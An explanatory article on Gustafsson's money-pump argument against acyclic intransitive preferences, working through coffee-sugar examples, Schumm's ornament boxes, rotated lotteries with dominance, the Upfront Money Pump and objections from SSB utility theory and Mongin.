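# Gustafsson's money pump for acyclic intransitive preferences

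## The intransitive preferences that ordinary money pumps miss

In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses, a money pump is a series of trades in which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The usual pump works on someone whose preferences run in a circle, so that she prefers one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. It doesn't rule out intransitive preferences in general, though many writers have thought it does, because some preferences are intransitive without running in a circle. In 2010 the philosopher Johan E. Gustafsson published a pump for these remaining cases in the journal *Dialectica*. "A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences" uses three lotteries to turn such preferences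 into a circle.

The gap matters because transitivity is one of the axioms behind expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend the theory's axioms one at a time with money pumps. To defend transitivity this way, he needs pumps that work against all intransitive preferences, including acyclic ones.

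### Preference, indifference and a cup of coffee

Here, a P b means that an agent strictly prefers a to b, and a I b means that the agent is indifferent, ranking the two exactly equal. In either case, a is at least as preferred as b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry lists some properties that most theorists treat as part of the meaning of these terms: if a P b, then b P a is false; if a I b, then b I a; and a P b and a I b are never both true.

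Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. This rules out a preferential gap (a # b), where the agent neither prefers one option nor ranks the two as equal. The 2010 argument concerns agents with complete preferences. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as preferred as y, and y as z, then x is at least as preferred as z.

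A coffee drinker can break the second requirement without seeming confused. Let a be a cup with three lumps of sugar, b a cup with one lump and c a cup with two. She can taste the difference between three lumps and one, and she prefers three. She can't taste a difference of one lump, and she cares only about taste. So a P b, b I c and a I c. Since b is at least as preferred as c, and c as a, transitivity requires b to be at least as preferred as a, but she prefers a to b.

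Examples like this go back at least to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a longer version with a thousand cups, each holding one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, but the first and last taste clearly different.

### The standard pump

The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the best-known version of the money-pump argument against intransitive preferences in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, and remarked that anyone who violates it acts in effect as a money pump. His example is a person who strictly prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If this person starts with a, he should be willing to pay something to replace it with c, then a little more to replace c with b, and a little more again to replace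 b with a. He then has what he started with, but less money.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ordinary money pump requires that the options can be combined with money and that each preferred swap is always worth some non-zero price, whatever the agent has already spent.

The idea is older than Tversky's paper. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) describe a Mr. S., whose cynical department head offers him a full professorship at $5,000 (a), an associate professorship at $5,500 (b) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (c). Mr. S. prefers a to b because the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary, and he prefers b to c for the same reason. But he prefers c to a, because the difference in salary is large enough to outweigh rank. Mr. S. pays the department head $25 to move from c to b and another $25 to move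 from b to a. The department head then points out that Mr. S. would rather have c. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes thank Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation for the inspiration.

Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have kept. He thinks they may instead have had in mind a complaint they also state outright, that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, and a strict cycle leaves no such option. That complaint doesn't apply to the coffee drinker. If she takes the three-lump cup, she prefers no other cup to it, and the same is true of the two-lump cup.

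Nor does the pump touch her. Tversky stated his conclusion about violations of transitivity in general, but the person in his illustration has a strict cycle. Gustafsson cites the passage as an example of a step that writers often skip, and credits Robert Nozick with having seen in 1963 that the step was there to take. (Tversky, for his part, did not conclude that intransitive choosers must be irrational. Rules of thumb that save effort and usually give good answers might be worth an occasional circle.)

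### Where it stalls

Suppose an agent with complete preferences violates transitivity. Then, for some options x, y and z, the agent ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, but doesn't rank x at least as high as z. Since the preferences are complete, the agent must strictly prefer z to x. Each of the other two relations can be strict preference or indifference, so there are four cases.

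| x and y | y and z | z and x | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| x P y | y P z | z P x | Strict cycle |
| x P y | y I z | z P x | PPI |
| x I y | y P z | z P x | PPI |
| x I y | y I z | z P x | PII |

The two middle rows show the same pattern with a different starting point. Relabelled, PPI-preferences are a P b, b P c, a I c, and PII-preferences are a P b, b I c, a I c. The coffee drinker has PII-preferences. Mr. S. would have PPI-preferences if an extra $1,000 exactly made up for the drop from full to assistant professor, instead of more than making up for it.

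The ordinary money pump fails on the coffee drinker. She is holding the three-lump cup (a), and the café owner wants to get her down to the one-lump cup (b), because she will then pay to go back to three lumps. She prefers three lumps to one, so she won't make that swap directly, and the owner has to take her through the two-lump cup (c). But she is indifferent between a and c, so she has no reason to swap them, let alone pay to do so. The same is true of the next swap, from c to b. An agent with PPI-preferences lacks a reason only for the move from a to c, but this still blocks the pump, because every profitable circuit includes that move.

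Changing the sequence of offers isn't enough alone to exploit these preferences. The textbook pump has a separate weakness, since an agent who foresees all the offers can stop trading partway, even with strictly cyclic preferences. Gustafsson describes a redesigned pump that exploits agents with such preferences even if they look ahead. But he notes that it fails against PPI- and PII-preferences because it, too, requires the agent to be willing to trade a for c.

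### Why "she might swap" isn't enough

Still, the coffee drinker *might* trade three lumps for two, since nothing in her preferences counts against it. She might then trade two for one, and then pay to get back to three. Davidson and his co-authors relied on something like this when they defended the transitivity of indifference. They argued that a man who thinks each option in a series is equal in value to the next, but the first is better than the last, will exchange the first for the last in "a series of equal swaps", which is inconsistent with his belief that the first is better. He only has to grant that there is a difference in value somewhere along the series, even if he can't detect where.

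Indifference makes each swap permissible but not required, so it doesn't follow that the agent will make it. In 2010, Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza distinguished forcing from non-forcing money pumps. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent, given its preferences, to take every step, and non-forcing if no step is irrational but at least one is optional. The series of equal swaps and the café owner's scheme are both non-forcing.

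Gustafsson gives two reasons why a non-forcing pump isn't enough. The first is that it makes a poor exploitation scheme. If the drinker accepts the two-lump cup and then declines everything else, the owner has only exchanged one cup for another that the drinker likes just as well, and has made no money. The second, deeper worry is that an agent may be able to block a non-forcing pump by adopting a further rule that doesn't conflict with its preferences. The coffee drinker could adopt a policy of keeping what she has whenever she is indifferent. She would then lose no money and still have the same intransitive preferences, which is awkward if the pump is meant to show that those preferences are irrational.

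Davidson and his co-authors could reply that she is at fault for merely being *open* to the loss. That may be true, but it needs its own argument, and someone who finds the coffee preferences reasonable will not find it compelling. She would not have this way out of a forcing pump.

### Paying a small bonus

The obvious fix is the small-bonus approach. The exploiter pays the agent a little to trade between options she ranks equally, and recovers more than that when she pays to trade for an option she prefers.

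Suppose the coffee drinker would pay ten cents to go from one lump to three. The café owner offers her a cent to take two lumps instead of three. She can't taste the difference and gains a cent, so she accepts. She accepts another cent to go from two lumps to one for the same reason. Then he charges her ten cents to go back to three lumps. She ends up with the cup she started with and eight cents less, but this time she had a positive reason for every trade. The exploiter needs to offer only one bonus, for the move from a to c, if the agent has PPI-preferences.

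The scheme assumes that if x I y, then the agent prefers x plus some money to y. The sum must be small, since the bonuses must add up to less than the exploiter gets back. This assumption seems harmless in the café, because the cups taste the same to her and taste is all she cares about in a cup, so an extra cent decides her preference.

It looks much less harmless when the options differ in many ways. Suppose someone is indifferent between a free trip to Florida and a free trip to California. If the Florida trip came with an extra dollar, many people would say they still didn't mind which trip they got, although they would certainly take Florida with the dollar over Florida without it. Gustafsson discusses a case of the same form, with Austin and Boston as the destinations, and traces it to the psychologist Frank Restle in 1961.

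Many philosophers think such a person has a preferential gap between the two trips and isn't indifferent, because an extra dollar would decide the matter if the trips were exactly equal. They treat these cases as evidence against completeness. But Thomas Raleigh points out that this inference requires some prior reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. If we assume completeness instead, the same cases yield an argument that transitivity fails. The 2010 argument assumes completeness, so its defender can't explain the trips case as a preferential gap.

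The traveller prefers Florida plus a dollar to Florida, but is indifferent between Florida and California, and between Florida plus a dollar and California. These are PII-preferences, the kind whose rationality is in dispute. The bonus premise amounts to a special case of transitivity, restricted to options that differ by a sum of money, and anyone who thinks that PII-preferences can be rational can offer the traveller's preferences as a counter-example. Using the premise against someone who holds that view therefore begs the question.

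A further pump meant to show that the traveller is irrational, and so to support the bonus premise independently, would have to assume that premise. Suppose she holds Florida plus a dollar. An exploiter swaps it for California, then swaps California for plain Florida, and keeps the dollar. She was indifferent at both steps, so this pump is non-forcing. To make it forcing, he would have to add a bonus at each step, and the two bonuses together must come to less than a dollar. A traveller unmoved by a whole dollar is unlikely to be moved by forty cents. The exploiter can count on her to trade only if the bonus premise already holds for these smaller sums, and a third pump in defence of that claim would need even smaller bonuses, so the regress never proves the premise. Gustafsson rejected the small-bonus approach in 2010, but in his 2022 book he defends a version of it on other grounds.

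### Schumm's boxes

The other repair involves no payments when the agent swaps options it is indifferent between. It builds a strict cycle from several sets of non-cyclic preferences, then runs the ordinary money pump on that cycle.

George Schumm published the best-known example in 1987. An agent is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. She prefers the red ball in box 1 to the red ball in box 2, the green ball in box 2 to the green ball in box 3, and the blue ball in box 3 to the blue ball in box 1. She is indifferent between any other two balls of the same color.

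Compare the boxes two at a time.

| Comparison | Red | Green | Blue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 with box 2 | Box 1 better | Equal | Equal | Box 1 P box 2 |
| Box 2 with box 3 | Equal | Box 2 better | Equal | Box 2 P box 3 |
| Box 3 with box 1 | Equal | Equal | Box 3 better | Box 3 P box 1 |

In every row, one box wins on one colour and ties on the other two, so she prefers it overall. The three results form a strict cycle, and a dealer in ornaments can now charge her for each swap. According to Gustafsson, Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a similar case in 1977, with options whose differences are too small to notice along three dimensions, none more important than the others.

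The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the boxes as a counter-example to the transitivity of strict preference, because each comparison looks reasonable and so the cycle may be reasonable too. Someone already convinced by the money pump against strict cycles will instead conclude from the same derivation that something must be wrong with the preferences over the balls.

What exactly would be wrong with them is harder to say, because the cycle needs three intransitive triples, one for each colour. Each column of the table has a single strict preference in it, and the cycle needs three. Nor could a colour with transitive preferences fill in for one of them. For the cycle to go through, the ball in box 1 must be at least as preferred as its counterpart in box 2, that one as its counterpart in box 3, and that one as the ball in box 1 again. If her preferences over balls of that colour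 are transitive, she can only satisfy all this by being indifferent between the three, and then the colour contributes nothing. (PPI-preferences supply two strict links each, so two such triples would do. One never does.)

So the pump works against an agent who has PII-preferences about red, green and blue balls, but not against the coffee drinker, whose preferences may be transitive about everything except sugar. She has one intransitive triple, and nothing in the boxes shows that this triple is irrational.

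A second drawback is that the step from colours to boxes assumes that the balls don't affect one another. A red ball that looks better alone may look worse beside a particular green one, so an agent who cares how the balls look together can prefer the better red ball without preferring the box it comes in. The same problem would arise if the café owner tried to make up the missing dimensions by serving the coffee drinker three cups in a day, because how she feels about the sugar in the last may well depend on the first two.

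## How three lotteries turn the preferences into a cycle

Gustafsson's 2010 pump has the same structure as Schumm's boxes, but with states of the world in place of colours. A state is one possible outcome of something uncertain, such as the roll of a die. A lottery assigns a prize to each state, and its holder gets only the prize for the state that occurs, whereas each box came with all three of its balls. So the coffee drinker will get a single cup and needn't consider how it goes with the others. The café owner can also use the same three cups in every state, so he needs only one intransitive triple.

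### The dominance principle

To get from preferences over cups to preferences over lotteries, Gustafsson uses a dominance principle. A rational agent strictly prefers one lottery to another if its prize is at least as preferred as the other's in every state and strictly preferred in at least one state with positive probability.

The probability condition excludes irrelevant advantages, such as a better cup if an ordinary die lands on seven. The principle also doesn't apply when each lottery has the better prize in some state, so applying it never involves weighing a gain in one state against a loss in another.

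The comparison also requires that exactly one of the states occurs, since otherwise it could leave out a case. And the states must be independent of the lotteries, so that choosing a lottery doesn't change how likely each state is. Suppose the café owner has two tickets, each good for three lumps if a die lands even and one lump if it lands odd, and the first ticket also comes with a biscuit. The first ticket is better however the die lands. But if the owner uses a die that always lands odd for people who hold the first ticket, and even for people who hold the second, the first gets them one lump and a biscuit while the second gets them three lumps. Anyone who cares more about sugar than biscuits should then take the second.

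In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) contrasts this principle with a weaker one that applies only if the agent strictly prefers one lottery's prize in every state. He says that everyone endorses the weaker principle and that Gustafsson's has fairly wide support. The pump requires Gustafsson's principle because the coffee drinker will be indifferent between the lotteries' prizes in two of the three states.

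Dominance does have an advantage over the premise behind the small-bonus approach, which the traveller's preferences seemed to contradict. Gustafsson points out that the usual counter-examples to transitivity aren't counter-examples to dominance. Someone can find the coffee drinker's preferences reasonable and still agree that she should prefer a ticket that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

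### The three lotteries

The lotteries pay out like this.

| | Prize in S1 | Prize in S2 | Prize in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L1 | a | b | c |
| Lottery L2 | b | c | a |
| Lottery L3 | c | a | b |

Each row has the prizes of the row above, moved one place to the left, with the first prize going to the end. An agent with PPI-preferences (a P b, b P c, a I c) compares the lotteries as follows.

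| Comparison | S1 | S2 | S3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with L2 | a P b | b P c | c I a | L1 P L2 |
| L2 with L3 | b P c | c I a | a P b | L2 P L3 |
| L3 with L1 | c I a | a P b | b P c | L3 P L1 |

With PII-preferences (a P b, b I c, a I c), there are more ties but the results are the same.

| Comparison | S1 | S2 | S3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with L2 | a P b | b I c | c I a | L1 P L2 |
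| L2 with L3 | b I c | c I a | a P b | L2 P L3 |
| L3 with L1 | c I a | a P b | b I c | L3 P L1 |

Either way, the agent now has a strict cycle, and nothing in the derivation assumed transitivity.

One strict preference is enough to produce the cycle because the outcomes rotate across the states. Every comparison sets a against b in one state, b against c in another, and c against a in the third. So the preference for a over b appears in all three comparisons, each time in a different state, whereas each preference in Schumm's boxes appears in only one comparison. The other two pairs just must not count against the lottery that the preference for a over b favours.

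For the coffee drinker, the owner can roll a die.

| | Die lands 1–2 | Die lands 3–4 | Die lands 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| L2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| L3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

On a 1 or 2, she would get three lumps from L1 and one from L2, and she prefers three. On a 3 or 4, she would get one from L1 and two from L2, and on a 5 or 6, two from L1 and three from L2, but she can't taste either difference. So L1 is better on two faces of the die and exactly as good on the other four. L2 has the same advantage over L3 on a 5 or 6, and L3 has it over L1 on a 3 or 4.

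If the die is fair, every ticket gives her a one-in-three chance of each cup. The circle comes from comparing the tickets face by face, and someone who looked only at the odds wouldn't see it. (The states don't have to be equally likely, but the agent must give each of them some probability.)

In his 2022 book, Gustafsson extends the construction by replacing the principle with eventwise dominance, which compares what two gambles give in each event and allows those prizes to be lotteries. He needs this because the transitivity axiom also covers preferences between uncertain prospects. For preferences between certain outcomes, such as cups of coffee, comparing prizes state by state is enough.

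He also extends the table to any number of options. The thousand cups that differ by a grain of sugar each can be listed with the sweetest first, then the least sweet, then the rest in order of increasing sweetness. The drinker strictly prefers the first cup to the second, and is indifferent between every other pair of neighbours and between the last cup and the first. A thousand lotteries over a thousand states, each shifted by one place, then form a strict cycle, and the exploiter doesn't have to work out which three cups make an intransitive triple.

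### Why foresight defeats the usual trades

The owner can now run the ordinary pump on the lotteries, as long as he finishes before he rolls the die. The drinker starts with L1. He offers her L3 for L1, then L2 for L3, then L1 for L2 plus a small charge. She prefers each offer to what she has, so if she takes each one as it comes, she ends up with L1 again, minus the charge.

This money pump works only if the agent doesn't think ahead. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) hold that the exploiter mustn't know anything the agent doesn't, since losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. So the agent has to know about all three offers from the start. But then she can use backward induction, which means predicting what she would choose at each later step and using those predictions to decide what to do now.

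If she reached the last offer, she would be holding L2 and would pay to swap it for L1. Accepting L2 at the previous offer therefore means ending up with L1 minus the charge. She prefers to keep L3, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between L3 and L1, and she takes L3. She has made one trade, to a lottery she prefers, and paid nothing.

Rabinowicz had published a pump in 2000 that gets around this. His exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers, and backward induction then leads the agent to accept all three trades and pay. But to decide on the first offer, she must predict what she would do after refusing it, and backward induction counts that refusal as irrational. If she had already made one irrational choice, she might reasonably doubt that her later choices would be rational, and without assuming that they would be, the argument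 for accepting fails.

### Paying at the start

The Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz introduced in 2020, avoids the problem by putting the payment first. In the lottery version, the drinker holds L1 and the owner makes up to three offers, stopping if the drinker accepts one.

1. She can pay a small charge to keep L1.
2. If she refuses, she can swap L1 for L2.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap L1 for L3.

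If she refuses all three offers, she keeps L1 and pays nothing.

At the third offer she would take L3, because L3 P L1. The second offer is therefore a choice between L2 and L3, and she would take L2. So the first offer is a choice between L1 with the charge and L2. If the charge is small enough that she still prefers L1, she pays for a ticket she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

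This is the redesigned pump that failed with the cups themselves because the drinker had no reason to swap a for c. With the lotteries, the corresponding swap is L1 for L3, which she does have a reason to make.

At each offer, backward induction recommends accepting, and accepting leaves no further choices. Rabinowicz calls such problems BI-terminating. The argument for accepting assumes only that the agent stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, in any situation she could reach without an irrational choice. This is a weaker assumption than his earlier pump requires. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. She would then still trust herself at the second offer. If refusing the second were also rational, she would expect to end up with L3, but she prefers L2 to L3, so refusing the second offer can't be rational. She would therefore take L2. But she prefers L1 with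 the charge to L2, so refusing the first offer wasn't rational.

Gustafsson accepts that paying looks rational for someone with her preferences, since she couldn't rely on herself to refuse three times. He objects to the preferences themselves. She can't get L1 for free because her cyclic preferences would lead her to give it up for L3 at the last offer.

### What the exploiter can charge

In the cycle, L1 P L2, but the pump works only if she prefers L1 *with the charge* to L2. Dominance doesn't guarantee this if the owner charges a cent however the die lands. On a 1 or 2, L1 is still better, because she would gladly pay a cent for three lumps rather than one. But on a 3 or 4, L1 would give her one lump and take a cent, while L2 would give her two lumps for free. She can't taste the difference, so she may well prefer L2's prize. The same is true on a 5 or 6. Each lottery would then have the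 better prize in some state, so dominance would no longer apply.

PPI-preferences help only a little. The agent may prefer b to c by enough to accept a small charge in S2. But in S3 she still has to compare c minus the charge with a, and she ranked c and a equally before the charge.

The owner can avoid this by charging only in S1. Let a⁻ be a with the charge, and suppose that a⁻ P b. The lottery he offers, L1⁻, gives a⁻, b and c in S1, S2 and S3, while L2 gives b, c and a. L1⁻ has the better prize in S1, and its prizes in S2 and S3 are at least as preferred as L2's. So L1⁻ P L2 by dominance, and the pump works. The only assumption about payment is that she would pay something to have a instead of b.

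In the earlier example, the drinker would pay ten cents to go from one lump to three, so the owner can charge her ten cents if the die lands on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. With a fair die, he makes a little over three cents on average. He risks nothing, because she keeps the ticket she already had.

Since she may end up paying nothing, this may not count as exploitation. Gustafsson bases his pumps on the principle that it is irrational to knowingly end up with a souring of something you could have kept by walking away. A souring is *certainly* worse in some respect, whereas L1⁻ is worse than L1 only if the die lands on 1 or 2. Still, she prefers L1 to L1⁻ by dominance, and knowingly risking paying for nothing isn't much easier to defend than knowingly paying for nothing.

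The owner can also make the payment certain by putting charges on the other tickets. This requires the further assumption that adding the same charge to two cups doesn't change her preference or indifference between them.

| Offer | Ticket | Charge on 1–2 | Charge on 3–4 | Charge on 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | L1 | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Second | L2 | none | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Third | L3 | none | 1 cent | none |
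| None accepted | L1 | none | none | none |

Each ticket carries one more charge than the ticket below it. The extra charge applies when the upper ticket gives three lumps and the lower one gives one, a difference she would happily pay a cent for. On every other roll, the charges match and she is indifferent between the cups. By dominance she prefers each ticket to the one below it, so the same backward induction leads her to accept the first offer, and she pays a cent however the die lands.

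Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use rising charges to extract far larger sums. They assume that the agent keeps her cyclic preferences however much the options cost, as long as the option she prefers costs only a cent more than the other. The exploiter can then add more and more offers before the existing ones, each costing a cent more than the one after it, until the agent pays over a million dollars at the first offer to keep what she had.

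### Is every strict preference worth something?

All of these pumps assume that an agent will give up something to get what she strictly prefers. Gustafsson makes this a requirement of rationality. If an agent prefers X to Y, she must also prefer some soured version of X, perhaps only very slightly worse than X, to Y. He applies the requirement directly to the lotteries, which gives him a sure charge on L1. The charges worked out above need it only for a and b. Without some such premise, an agent could escape every pump by never being willing to give up anything. What she gives up doesn't have to be money. If she doesn't mind losing a cent but does mind waiting, the owner could make her wait a little longer for her coffee.

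But there may be no payment small enough. If a cent is the smallest coin and no smaller loss matters to her, she might prefer a to b and still refuse to give up a cent for it. In a footnote, Gustafsson suggests a probabilistic version of the premise for such cases, in which she would accept some *chance* of being charged. The exploiter would then collect only some of the time but would still risk nothing.

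That resembles charging only in S1, but it solves a different problem. Making S1 less likely won't persuade someone who refuses to pay a cent for a over b, because dominance compares the prizes within S1, however unlikely S1 is. The owner has to make the charge uncertain within S1 too. For example, he could collect the cent only if the die lands on 1 or 2 and he then draws the ace of spades from a pack of cards. In S1 her ticket would then pay a lottery between a and a minus a cent, and eventwise dominance allows lotteries as prizes.

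A short online post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, argues that even this may not be enough. Arbitrarily small payments may not exist, and arbitrarily small probabilities may not either, because a physical device has to produce them. Nobody could flip enough coins to produce a chance of one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. So an agent's preference for A over B could be too weak for it to pay even the smallest charge anyone could arrange. One commenter replies that a dollar due only if a cheap lottery ticket wins is a small enough charge for practical purposes. A response to this comment says that even a one-in-a-billion chance of paying may be too much, because only the agent can decide what it prefers.

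Gustafsson's premise requires only that the slight souring be possible, so the limits of real coins don't refute it. Someone could still insist that a preference might be too weak to outweigh any chance of any loss. According to the post, such an agent would be almost indistinguishable from one indifferent between all the options, although it would willingly trade around the circle for free. The objection also applies equally to the ordinary pump against strict cycles, and it doesn't help a coffee drinker who would pay ten cents for two more lumps of sugar.

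## Objections to the lottery construction

The lotteries turn the coffee drinker's preferences into a strict cycle only if she accepts dominance. Someone who finds her preferences over the cups reasonable, and strict cycles unreasonable, can instead conclude that dominance is false. That response is fair only if there is some reason to doubt dominance other than wanting to save the preferences.

### Does dominance beg the question?

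Gustafsson answers that the usual counter-examples to transitivity are not counter-examples to dominance. This is true of the coffee-cup and free-trip examples, which involve no lotteries, but someone might have another reason to doubt dominance.

An agent who cares only about the chances of the prizes doesn't care which faces of the die go with which cup. With a fair die, all three tickets offer the same chances, so she is indifferent between them. Dominance requires her to prefer L1 to L2, so her indifference conflicts with it before anyone has offered a trade. She can defend her indifference by pointing out that L2 is only L1 with the faces relabelled, and that she sees no reason to pay for different labels.

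This conflict couldn't arise if her preferences over cups were complete and transitive, because a ticket that was never worse and sometimes better would also give her better chances. So anyone who accepts both principles has an argument against acyclic intransitive preferences without a pump. (Gustafsson describes a similar clash for strict cycles in a footnote to his 2022 book.) Anyone who accepts only the principle about chances escapes the pump, because she never reaches the cycle.

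That might look like an empty refusal if she had nothing to say about tickets with unequal chances. But Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, sets out a theory that tells her how to compare them. It uses a function φ of two lotteries, which is positive if the agent prefers the first, negative if she prefers the second and zero if she is indifferent. The function is skew-symmetric, so swapping the lotteries reverses the sign. It is also bilinear, which for lotteries like these means that

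φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y),

where the sum runs over every pair of a prize x from p and a prize y from q. The theory is known as SSB utility, and it doesn't require transitivity.

The following figures apply Fishburn's formula to Gustafsson's lotteries and aren't in either author's work. Suppose PII-preferences have φ(a, b) = 1 and φ(b, c) = φ(a, c) = 0, so only the pairings of a with b count, and suppose S1, S2 and S3 have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then L1 gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, L2 with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and L3 with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

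| Comparison | First gives a, second gives b | First gives b, second gives a | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with L2 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | +0.19 |
| L2 with L3 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | −0.11 |
| L3 with L1 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | −0.01 |

She ranks L1 first, L3 second and L2 last, so there is no cycle to exploit. Changing the probabilities wouldn't produce one either, as long as every state has a nonzero probability. With these values of φ, she prefers whichever ticket has the higher ratio of a's probability to b's, and ranking tickets by a ratio can't produce a cycle.

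The drawback is that she violates dominance twice, since dominance requires L2 P L3 and L3 P L1. Her preference for L3 over L2 is hard to defend if she knows how the tickets work. She is indifferent between their prizes in S1 and S2, but in S3 she gets one lump from L3 and three from L2, so L3 is sometimes worse and never better.

Fishburn might not defend this choice, because he is comfortable judging prospects by their probabilities alone only when the underlying events are causally independent. His formula multiplies the probabilities as if each ticket had its own roll, but one roll settles all three. If φ instead compares the prizes that two tickets give on the *same* roll, weighted by the probability of that roll, the preferences are cyclic again, with values of +0.5 for L1 over L2, +0.2 for L2 over L3 and +0.3 for L3 over L1.

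An agent can still insist that only the chances of each outcome matter, even when a single die roll determines the outcome of every lottery. She can do this without rejecting every form of dominance, since *Stochastic Dominance Without Transitive Preferences* defines a dominance relation that applies to intransitive preferences and agrees with the usual one when preferences are transitive. Gustafsson's principle assumes something this agent has a principled reason to deny, so he would need another argument against her, such as one that uses small bonuses. But the coffee drinker's defenders usually appeal to what she can taste, which gives them no reason to ignore which cup she would get on each roll.

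### Ruling out a state

Mongin doesn't question dominance, and he thinks the extended argument is valid but restricted in scope. His first objection is that the pump needs three states that the agent considers possible. An exploiter can describe his roulette wheel to her, but she may not believe him, and the argument depends on her own probabilities. If she assigns zero probability to one of the states, the cycle can break.

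Suppose the coffee drinker is certain that the die won't land on 3 or 4. L3 had an advantage over L1 only on those faces, so L3 P L1 no longer holds, though L1 P L2 and L2 P L3 still do. Mongin says that the agent in the equivalent case ends up with "a well behaved ordering". But later in the same note he states the principle that an agent is indifferent between two bets if she is indifferent between their prizes in every event. The drinker is indifferent between L1's and L3's prizes on every roll she thinks possible, so L1 I L3. She now has PPI-preferences over the tickets, which no longer form a strict cycle but still violate transitivity.

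The objection is also weaker against someone who starts with PPI-preferences over the cups. For any two of her tickets, she then strictly prefers one ticket's cup to the other's in two states, so she can rule out any one state and still have the full cycle.

The owner can redraw the tickets. If the drinker rules out only 3 and 4, he can use 1, 2, and 5–6 as his three states. If she distrusts the die altogether, he can look for something else she is unsure about. He couldn't construct the lottery for an agent who was certain about everything, but her preferences would still be irrational on Gustafsson's view, because Gustafsson assumes that preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. So the argument requires only that someone with the drinker's preferences could be unsure how a die will land.

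### When the state changes what she wants

Mongin regards his second objection as the deeper one. The table of lotteries assumes that the agent ranks a, b and c the same way in every state, but she might not. His example is a rock climber choosing a climb for next year without knowing what shape he will be in. The options are Mont Blanc (a, 4,810 metres), Gran Paradiso (b, 4,061 metres) and Monte Rosa (c, 4,633 metres). If he is in excellent shape (S1), all three will be equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape (S2), all three will be equally horrendous. He cares which he climbs only if he is in fair shape (S3). Even then he can't tell two climbs apart unless their heights differ enough, so he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso and is indifferent between the other pairs.

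If the exploiter uses these states, only S3 can produce a preference between tickets. In S3, L1 gives Monte Rosa, L2 gives Mont Blanc and L3 gives Gran Paradiso. So the climber prefers L2 to L3, is indifferent between L1 and each of the others, and has PII-preferences over the tickets as well. Rearranging the prizes wouldn't help, because the climber has a strict preference in only one state. Mongin's general condition is that the exploiter needs at least three strict preferences in total across the states, and that three are enough.

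Some kinds of dependence don't block the pump. Suppose an agent is superstitious about the colours on a roulette wheel. She prefers a to b on red and green but b to a on blue, and is otherwise indifferent. The original lotteries no longer form a cycle, but other lotteries do.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | a | a | c |
| Second ticket | c | b | b |
| Third ticket | b | c | a |

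The first ticket beats the third because of red, the third beats the second because of green, and the second beats the first because of blue. (This is Mongin's example with the letters changed and one prize corrected. In his table the third ticket pays a on blue, and dominance then can't rank it against the second.)

Mongin anticipates the obvious reply to the climber example, which is to spin a wheel and let its colours decide the climb. A state has to cover everything the agent is uncertain about, so adding the wheel gives nine states, one for each combination of shape and colour. The climber's preferences differ across the three states that share a colour, so Mongin says that no colour corresponds to a definite preference.

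But dominance can compare the tickets across all nine states. Let L1 give Mont Blanc on red, Gran Paradiso on blue and Monte Rosa on green, with the other tickets rotated as before. In the six states where the climber is in excellent or mediocre shape, every comparison is a tie. If he is in fair shape and the wheel lands on red, L1 is better because it gives Mont Blanc while L2 gives Gran Paradiso. L1 and L2 tie in the other two fair-shape states. So L1 P L2, and the other two links follow in the same way, provided he thinks fair shape is possible with each colour. The nine states contain three strict preferences, as Mongin's condition requires.

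The reply is harder to defend if the example changes slightly. Suppose the climber would prefer Gran Paradiso to Mont Blanc in mediocre shape, because Gran Paradiso is lower, but prefers Mont Blanc overall when he doesn't know his shape. On red, L1 is now better if he is in fair shape and worse if he is in mediocre shape, so we can't use dominance to compare L1 with L2 state by state.

Gustafsson's later principle, eventwise dominance, can handle this case because it allows uncertain prizes. On red, L1 gives "Mont Blanc, whatever shape I'm in", and L2 gives "Gran Paradiso, whatever shape I'm in". If the colour tells him nothing about his shape and doesn't matter to him in itself, he should prefer the Mont Blanc gamble on red, just as he does without the wheel. If he is still indifferent in the other overall comparisons, his preferences over the lotteries are cyclic again.

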